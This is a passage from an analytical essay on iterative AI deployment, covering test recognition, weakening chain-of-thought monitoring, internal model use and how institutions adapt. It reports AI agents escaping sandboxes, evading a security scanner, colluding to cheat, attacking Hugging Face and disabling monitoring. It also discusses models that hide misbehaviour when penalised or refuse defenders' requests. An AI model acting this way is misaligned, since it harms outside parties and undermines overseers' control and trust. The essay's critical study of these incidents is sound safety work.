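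A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, but GPT-5.2 sometimes did. In one group of tests for scheming, it mentioned that someone was testing its alignment in 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. It reasoned about how its overseers worked in 61.9 percent of the scheming tests and 0.12 percent of real conversations. These thoughts were also more likely to influence what it did in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

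These figures cover only one model, so they can't show a trend, but OpenAI says models have become better at telling when they're being tested. If this continues, good test results will become weaker evidence of safety with each generation, because a model can score well either by being safer or by being better at recognising tests.

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem. GPT-5.2 took simulated conversations for tests only 5.1 percent of the time, about as often as it did real ones. But this works because the conversations are old and ordinary. To find out what a model would do with a dangerous new ability, testers have to invent a situation, which the model can more easily recognise as a test. Realistic tests are therefore weakest on new dangers, where it is also most doubtful that lessons from weaker models hold.

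### When monitoring gets harder

Developers had hoped that software that checks a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions would keep working from one model to the next. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. Astra's system card then reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning, compared with earlier models.

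The safeguard clearly worked less well on a stronger model, although Astra evaded the monitors mainly when instructed to and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. A fall in warnings is also harder to interpret when less is visible to the monitors. Tests that measure what a model did, such as whether it attacked a tempting target, are more trustworthy here than tests that depend on what it wrote about its plans.

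Some common failures can be detected without seeing the model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the chain of thought from the software that graded the WildChat answers, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. They expect the reasoning to matter more for some failures than for others, and deception is an obvious candidate.

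A developer's design choices can also make an old tool useless. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model runs the same internal layers several times and so can do more of its work without writing it down. The safety experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its precedent and take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. If the experts are right, what developers have spent years learning about monitoring written reasoning may be of little use for later models.

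### Higher stakes without a jump

Good behaviour can also fail to carry over without a sudden change in the model or its abilities. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses an artificial agent that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule. In one version, the agent gives each goal a fixed weight and becomes more likely to break the rule as the task becomes more valuable, even where people would never want it to.

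Some invented numbers show what this means for a safety record. Let $v$ be the value of the task, and let the agent break the rule with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,10-v}}$$

For a task worth 1, the model breaks the rule about once in 8,000 attempts, so a trial of 1,000 such tasks would most likely find nothing wrong. For a task worth 10 it breaks the rule half the time, and for a task worth 20 almost always. The rate rises smoothly with the value of the task. The clean trial was accurate about small tasks, but it provides very little evidence about large ones, which people give to a model only once they trust it.

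Brennan and colleagues find that an agent does better if it learns from experience which situations call for obedience and which call for completing the task, based on what people reward. The more such experience it has, the longer it takes to undo what it learned by training it on tasks alone. But the agent can still break rules while it is learning. When a single violation could end the deployment, a built-in prohibition may be safer than learning, although a mistaken prohibition also has drawbacks.

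This is a mathematical model supplemented with experiments on small neural networks, and the researchers don't claim that commercial language models work the same way. Still, it undermines the idea that lessons transfer simply because progress is continuous.

### Failures nobody can learn from

So far, when a lesson from a weaker model has failed to hold for a stronger one, the developer has been surprised and has had to correct the next model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is concerned about a failure that no one could correct. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which presents its author's views and not necessarily the institute's, accepts that science needs observation but argues that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that would probably kill everyone.

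The argument depends on a difference between weak and strong systems. When a weak model misbehaves, people can switch it off, study it and train a better one. A model able to overpower its makers could prevent all three. Trial and error works only if people can still act after the error, and in this case nobody could. If there is a decent chance of such an outcome, people should wait until someone knows how to avoid it.

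MIRI's piece also rejects the suggestion that without deployment, people can only speculate. People already have evidence that more intelligent creatures gain power over less intelligent ones, because humans have done it for 50,000 years, and many large animal species died out around the time people reached their region. This supports concern about a system much cleverer than its makers, though the analogy is loose because those animals didn't design humans or train them to be helpful.

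OpenAI itself has given a stronger reason to expect a lesson from weaker models not to transfer. In 2023 it wrote that its techniques for aligning AI "will not scale to superintelligence", because they rely on people supervising the model and people can't reliably supervise something much smarter than they are. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help to solve this problem. MIRI objects that an AI able to solve it may already be able to cause a catastrophe, since nobody knows how far apart those two levels of ability are, or whether they differ at all.

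### Many small tests

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that MIRI imagines a single leap, while small steps turn that leap into a series of tests. Each model is only slightly more capable than the ones people have already managed, so any problem should show while it is still fairly harmless.

Safety engineers have developed versions of this idea for self-driving cars. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out that engineers traditionally expect the first unit sold to be safe enough already, which may be impossible to prove with machine learning. Koopman and Wagner would accept some uncertainty at launch if the expected level of safety is acceptable and feedback then reduces the uncertainty quickly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another approach,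 "confidence bootstrapping", which permits only as much driving at each stage as the safety record supports, so that each safe stretch justifies a longer one.

The rule of three shows why this helps. A developer that goes from a million clean uses straight to a billion may face 3,000 failures. If it only doubles the number of uses each time, the next stage adds $n$ uses at a failure rate of at most about $3/n$, so it can expect at most about three failures and can then stop to fix the fault. This argument is very good for most of what goes wrong with chatbots.

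But three failures are acceptable only if people can survive them. A more capable model may also have a different failure rate, whereas doubling the number of uses leaves the model unchanged. Small risks also add up over many steps. If each step had a 98 percent chance of revealing its problems harmlessly, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 20 steps without harm would be about 67 percent.

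To answer MIRI, a defender of small steps has to assume that a dangerous tendency will cause a visible, survivable failure before models are strong enough for such a failure to be fatal. The attack on Hugging Face fits this assumption fairly well, since it was alarming, did limited damage and led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. The defender also has to assume that the repair removes the tendency and not just its visible signs. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, and with enough pressure the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. A developer that did this by accident would stop seeing warnings and conclude that the repair had worked.

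MIRI's position also rests on assumptions. It assumes that failure becomes irreversible above some level of ability, and that behaviour below that level is a poor guide to behaviour above it. The second assumption would hold for a model that behaves well only while it is too weak to get away with behaving badly, and such a model is harder to rule out as models get better at recognising tests. But nobody has shown that training produces one by default.

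Delay makes the next step safer only if researchers can use the time to learn how to control stronger systems, through theory and by studying the models they already have. Otherwise, they face the same risk later. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them, researchers who had stopped then would have had little to study.

The two sides also disagree about who has to prove their assumptions. MIRI's piece puts the burden on the company that wants to build the system. OpenAI concedes that its hope of using greater intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven", and expects to gather much of the evidence by building more capable systems.

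## What happens when the strongest models are used internally first?

A developer can learn about a stronger model without releasing it, by letting its own staff use it first. Companies would do this anyway, because researchers want the best available model for their research, programmers want it to write code, and safety teams have to run it to find out what it can do. Around May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry.

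Internal use as a step before public release looks close to what van de Poel asks for. The users are few and know the system is experimental, and the company can switch it off without affecting customers. His condition 4 requires those in charge to contain risks as far as they reasonably can, and a trial inside one company is about the most contained form of real use.

But internal use also means that companies have models the public can't see. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before the public did, and some models are never released. The model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a model that stays internal may never get one. Society can't adapt to a model it doesn't know about, and this matters more if the company is using that model to build the next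 one.

### A trial on OpenAI's own staff

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI published its account of the long-running model that kept looking for ways out of its sandbox. In one test the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging tool, but the contest's rules called for a submission on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions, then submitted its result on GitHub. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private answers. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and openly explained why in its reasoning.

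OpenAI's older controls judged one action at a time, but each step towards a forbidden result could look acceptable by itself. So the company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

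Much of that is fair. OpenAI checked its repairs and published the result, which it had not done for the filters it built after GPT-3. But the check was weak. OpenAI gave no figures and defined low severity rather too broadly. In one of the missed cases, the model tried, for no good reason, to get into other employees' machines. In another, it tried to shut down every program it could on its own machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

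Containment also failed in a small way. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but it could not withdraw the idea because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 picked up the idea too. The idea was a good one, and its spread did no harm.

The trial worked because few people had access and OpenAI was watching and could stop it. A public release weakens all three conditions, so the episode supports a long internal stage more than it supports the release that follows.

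The remedy also depends on monitoring, which later turned out to be less secure than it had seemed. In early October OpenAI reported that agents used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to a lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These may not have been the monitors the remedy depends on, but a company that relies on monitoring to make internal use safe also has to protect the monitor from the model.

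### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators found that the company's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit security flaws, not doing everyday work for staff. They escaped their isolated environment and searched other companies' systems for answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents helped each other cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack.

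Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, bore most of the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took control of part of another party's application on Modal, a cloud service, and used credentials that customers of several services had left exposed. These outsiders had never agreed to take part in the test, while OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

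Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the worst of the attack, and told the public on 21 July.

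OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew, but it could have known earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The technical report gives the dates:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
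- On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked some of the routes they had used.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. By the next day agents were on the internet again.

The leaders handling the incident did not understand what the message board meant, although other people in the company had seen it. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

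Condition 4 doesn't require perfect containment, and even a careful company can fail to contain agents that exploit previously unknown flaws, as these did. But OpenAI was running a very capable model with fewer safeguards than its products have. Switching off the refusals was justified, because OpenAI can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI wasn't watching more closely. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. It already had a reasonable means of containment and did not use it, so it failed condition 4 here.

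The strongest model had the weakest safeguards while it was used internally, which reverses the usual order of a staged release in one important respect.

Common Dreams quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to calling the agents "rogue". She pointed out that OpenAI had given them the task and the access, and that few people understand the limits of sandboxes. Her objection is partly about words, since OpenAI had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face. But if the attack came from faulty rewards and a leaky sandbox, it was a more ordinary engineering failure, and OpenAI has less excuse for it.

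### Other outsiders

Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. The tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest about three months later.

OpenAI's models had also reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to a complaint California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI said in October that it had notified affected organisations.

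Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not necessarily attacks on outsiders, and no court had ruled on Bonta's claims when the reports appeared. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives this some support, reporting that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But if many companies fail to contain their models in the same way, the case for running such tests on the present terms is weaker.

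### Rules for models that nobody has released

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argued for outside oversight a year before these incidents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that companies might soon use their best models to automate AI research without anyone outside noticing. It warned that a model with hidden aims could influence its successors while people understood less and less of the work, and that a single company could gain enough power to threaten democratic government. Apollo pointed out that other dangerous industries face rules long before a product reaches a customer. It wanted companies to decide who may use an internal model and for what, set up internal oversight bodies, and share information with governments.

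The attack on Hugging Face was much smaller than either danger, but it supports Apollo's premise that an unreleased model can affect people outside the company. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy drew the same conclusion in July and called for regulating the strongest internal models in particular.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state's emergency office, but these summaries don't go to the public. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A company could have many break-ins on the scale of the one at Hugging Face without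 reaching that level.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. This covers internal use before a release quite well. The code's requirements are less clear for a model that a company never puts on the European market, because the law behind the code mainly covers models that are put on that market.

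METR has tried a voluntary arrangement that does not depend on models being released. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically. Outsiders learn more about what developers have internally this way, but the developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

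### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI had already let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's full report, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all, rather than the two originally planned. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and thought, and they took no payment. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions.

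The investigators' agreement with OpenAI let them examine the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not whether the safeguards had worked or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. Readers on the forum LessWrong noticed further limits of the *Brief independent investigation*. The investigators could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack, to read the records.

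In September, after Anthropic had promised to take in independent evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". OpenAI's more detailed plan later that month covered more subjects but was more cautious about access. Outside groups would assess models during training, internal use and public release, and would investigate serious incidents, but they would get only "proportionate" access that respected security and trade secrets, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

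On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. thezvi quotes most of the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitors, awaits agreement |
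| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the results. In Apollo's case, it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. OpenAI keeps a good deal of control, but readers will be able to see some of the places where it used that control.

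Transluce's terms are worse for the public because Transluce can't tell outsiders what it finds in models that exist only inside OpenAI, the kind they know least about.

Critics mostly welcomed the work but objected to its name. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news may well decide to keep quiet.

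Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team. It compares the terms with METR's October standard, which called for roughly the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

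Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also thought that the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. They may have a grievance, but they also know better than most people what outside investigators could see.

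OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the assessors were getting "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded assessment had no agreed standards yet, that OpenAI expected to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. These are decent reasons to start small, and OpenAI acted voluntarily, but the assessors got less access than Altman had said he would give.

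The missing access matters because of what went wrong in the summer. METR's study of a training run could be very useful, because OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a run that contributed to the model behind the attack. But access to a model alone wouldn't reveal why the on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June, or why a team's observation in May didn't reach the people in charge. An assessor would have to read staff messages and talk to staff freely.

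The August investigators could not study that question, and thezvi notes that none of the four new assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The closest planned work is a second study by Transluce, which will last about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results affect its decisions to release a model, but the announcement doesn't mention decisions about models it keeps for internal use.

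## Has society used the time to adapt?

Gradual release is meant to give everybody else time to adapt, as well as to teach OpenAI. But schools, legislatures and software maintainers may learn very little from a model even when its developer learns a great deal.

Almost any change that follows a release can look like adaptation, so a strict definition helps. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who can get it. A filter that makes a model refuse dangerous requests therefore doesn't count. The paper gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving him access. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its staff's contact details, reduce its chance of success by training them, or limit the damage by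 keeping false documents on its servers for him to steal.

To adapt to AI, people have to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, then repeat the cycle as the technology changes. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it does this well. Understanding an AI system or passing a law about it completes only part of the cycle. They cite smoking as a warning, because society took decades to act on its dangers after they were widely understood.

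### A limited window

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available to adapt an "adaptation buffer". It is the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner observes that the best models cost more and more to train, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A skill that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later.

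Developers can give society more time to adapt by delaying a capability's wide availability for a while, and forecasters can do so by seeing it coming sooner, so that work starts earlier. Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together. She is also much less hopeful about adapting to AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of living with machines smarter than they are.

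Her idea fits iterative deployment imperfectly. When a company releases a model, the public learns that a capability exists and starts adapting, but the release can also give that capability to the people the public needs protection from. If the company announces and releases the model on the same day, any remaining buffer depends on the model's safeguards.

Van de Poel's condition 7 requires only that the experiment not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises, so it could be met even if society is unprepared for a particular model. But it could fail during a burst of activity that exhausts the people who would have to deal with the next surprise.

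### A head start on hackers

Cybersecurity offers the clearest test, because we know both when defenders got a head start and when they made repairs. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public. The defenders included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits, according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*.

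Large organisations used the time well. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. These are mostly Anthropic's summaries of its partners' results, but patching a browser is real adaptation because it protects users whichever model an attacker has.

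Open-source software did worse. Anyone can use its code for free, much of the Internet runs on it, and volunteers often maintain it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they were already dealing with a flood of poor bug reports that other people had produced with AI. These figures were early, since maintainers normally get 90 days to patch a flaw before it becomes public, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon.

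More patches followed, but new reports arrived faster. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, which tracks flaws of every severity, showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports on 22 May and 629 patches for 5,087 reports on 2 November. The share patched had doubled to about 12 percent, but the number of unpatched reports had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At the average rate of those five months, patching those 4,458 would take nearly four years.

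That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports are wrong or duplicate others. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). But maintainers still have to read false reports before dismissing them. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request reports and sort them themselves, which moves work from Anthropic's queue to theirs.

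VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, compared with 629 on the dashboard, because it includes only flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but the low number could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, which was the purpose of the project.

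VulnCheck's count of findings marked as duplicates, which rose from two to 1,670 between September and November, is more worrying for the idea of a buffer. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. The people who found these duplicates reported them, but an attacker with a good model could find the same flaws and keep quiet.

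The project therefore strengthened organisations that could pay engineers to fix their own code, but put more strain on volunteers. Under condition 7 this is a real drawback, because the same volunteers would have to respond to a serious attack on their software. Anthropic seems to have noticed the problem, as *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying patches.

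### How long did the lead last?

In April Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told people to prepare for such abilities to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months". Part of Mythos Preview's lead disappeared in less than six months. It was the first model to complete both of the simulated network attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as tests. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol completed one of them, a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones", in seven of ten attempts, up from two of ten for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's customers were using Sol by 10 August, four months after Glasswing began.

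One simulation doesn't show that the two models are equal, and OpenAI's filters block much of what an attacker would want from Sol. On this measure, the exclusive lead lasted at most about four months, but the buffer against attackers lasts until they can get around the filters or download an equally capable model without any.

OpenAI also gave some defenders a head start. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testers who first got GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities included the United States government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI wouldn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check whether the places most in need of protection, such as small water companies, were among them. On 3 September, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical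 help for essential services, a commitment that at least addresses the right problem.

Nine weeks later, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of approved customers. OpenAI said the model outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Any advantage the first testers had over other professional defenders was therefore short-lived.

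Some of the repairs are easy to verify. In August, Google fixed a serious flaw in Chrome that OpenAI had found with an earlier cyber model, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes two more cases. The European Union's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are public. Poland's cyber response team found six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik routers. The Polish case comes closest to completing the cycle, because the team then confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks it had observed.

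OpenAI reported larger numbers for GPT-6 Cyber, which it said had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and written attacks for 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the Internet. The Vanguard USA, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that the maintainers had patched them all. If so, they were patched much faster than the flaws Glasswing found in open-source software, possibly because OpenAI had prepared patches along with the Linux findings.

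Safeguards can also get in defenders' way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models had often refused many defenders' requests. Forlini writes that during the July attack on Hugging Face, the company asked Anthropic's models for help against OpenAI's agents, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model.

OpenAI responded with two levels of access for people whose identity and work it has checked. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from its general models, while Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work. In August, OpenAI tested them on advanced requests, such as developing a chain of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of the requests with normal access and 2 percent with Blue access, while the Red model answered 95 percent. Most defenders don't need to write attacks, and OpenAI recommends that they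 start with Blue. But some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, restricting access leaves some of the people it is meant to help with less time to prepare.

### Schools

Teachers got access to ChatGPT on the same day as their pupils, in the middle of a school year, so schools could not prepare for it in advance. Homework that a chatbot could do became poor evidence of what a pupil knew.

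Universities adapted to generative AI, but more slowly than their students. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found in its 2025 survey that 88 percent of undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Only 42 percent thought staff were well equipped to help them with it, though that was up from 18 percent the year before.

Some universities changed how they assess students. In 2025 the University of Sydney began to separate supervised assessments, in which teachers control whether students use AI, from open ones, in which students may use it. This is more honest than a ban nobody can enforce. It protects the meaning of a degree, but it doesn't ensure that students learn as much as they used to, since supervised exams may only show that they have learned less.

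The best-known experiment on learning gives some reason for concern. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that safeguarded learning by giving hints teachers had helped to design rather than answers, or without AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better in practice, and the harm to exam results largely disappeared.

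So adaptation is possible here, and it doesn't require anything unusual. But the pupils took part in autumn 2023, and teachers couldn't have used the published result until 2025. The study also covers only a few lessons in one subject, so it can't show whether the effect lasts over years of schooling. If it does, it matters for condition 7, because people who learned less at school will be worse at noticing when an AI system is wrong.

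### A law and a doubling time

Laws take longer still. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a state law on AI, in July 2026. The audits it requires start in 2028, about 18 months after the signing if they begin in January.

Anthropic wrote in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, was doubling about every four months. If this trend continues, 18 months hold 4.5 doublings:

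$$2^{18/4} = 2^{4.5} \approx 23$$

If a model could do a day's work when the governor signed the law, its successor would be able to do about a month's work, a task 23 times as long, when the audits began. This result is very sensitive to the assumed doubling time. If each doubling took eight months, the task would be just under five times as long. Being able to do a task 23 times as long also does not make a model 23 times as dangerous.

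An audit in 2028 can still examine the models of 2028, so the law need not be out of date when it takes full effect. There are decent reasons for a delay, since auditors have to be hired and trained, and the argument over OpenAI's assessors in November 2026 showed that nobody had agreed what proper access looks like. But even an ordinary preparation period spans several generations of models, so developers will release many models without this check before the law takes full effect.

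### Would anyone have adapted without the releases?

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly reply that adaptation may be slow, but there would have been less pressure to adapt without public releases. Universities, for example, would have had little reason to redesign their exams for a model that students couldn't use.

The reply is weaker for schools than it seems. A university that reforms its exams because of ChatGPT is repairing damage that ChatGPT caused. Such reforms count in favour of the release only if similar chatbots would have arrived anyway and schools were better off meeting an early, weak one. That is plausible, but then the benefit comes from starting early, and schools could have started even earlier if OpenAI had warned them and let some teachers try the product first.

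Cybersecurity comes closer to offering a comparison, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. Within seven weeks, Anthropic's partners had found thousands of serious flaws, and software companies were issuing far more patches. Publicity and limited access were evidently enough to make well-resourced organisations act. Bernardi and colleagues cite an earlier case of preparation, in which two American research agencies invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws. Pressure for rules can also arise without a release. California sued OpenAI after an attack carried out mainly by a model the company never meant to release.

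There is also evidence on the other side. Anthropic says Glasswing prompted many organisations outside the project to check their own code with models that were already public. In three weeks, businesses used one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. OpenAI reports that since a preview of its Codex Security tool began in March, reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed. These include findings of every kind, so the total isn't directly comparable with Glasswing's count of serious flaws. But a private programme with 50 partners could hardly have reached as many ordinary companies.

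Nobody can rerun the years since 2022 without ChatGPT, and the comparison with Mythos Preview is imperfect because its partners had already lived through several years of public chatbots. They knew what a language model was and had reason to believe Anthropic's warning. The public had no such experience in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2. The first releases probably made later warnings more credible, but this supports having released ChatGPT more than it supports releasing each new model to everyone within days. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time, which helps defenders only if each stage lasts long enough for them to finish some repairs.

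## Who consented?

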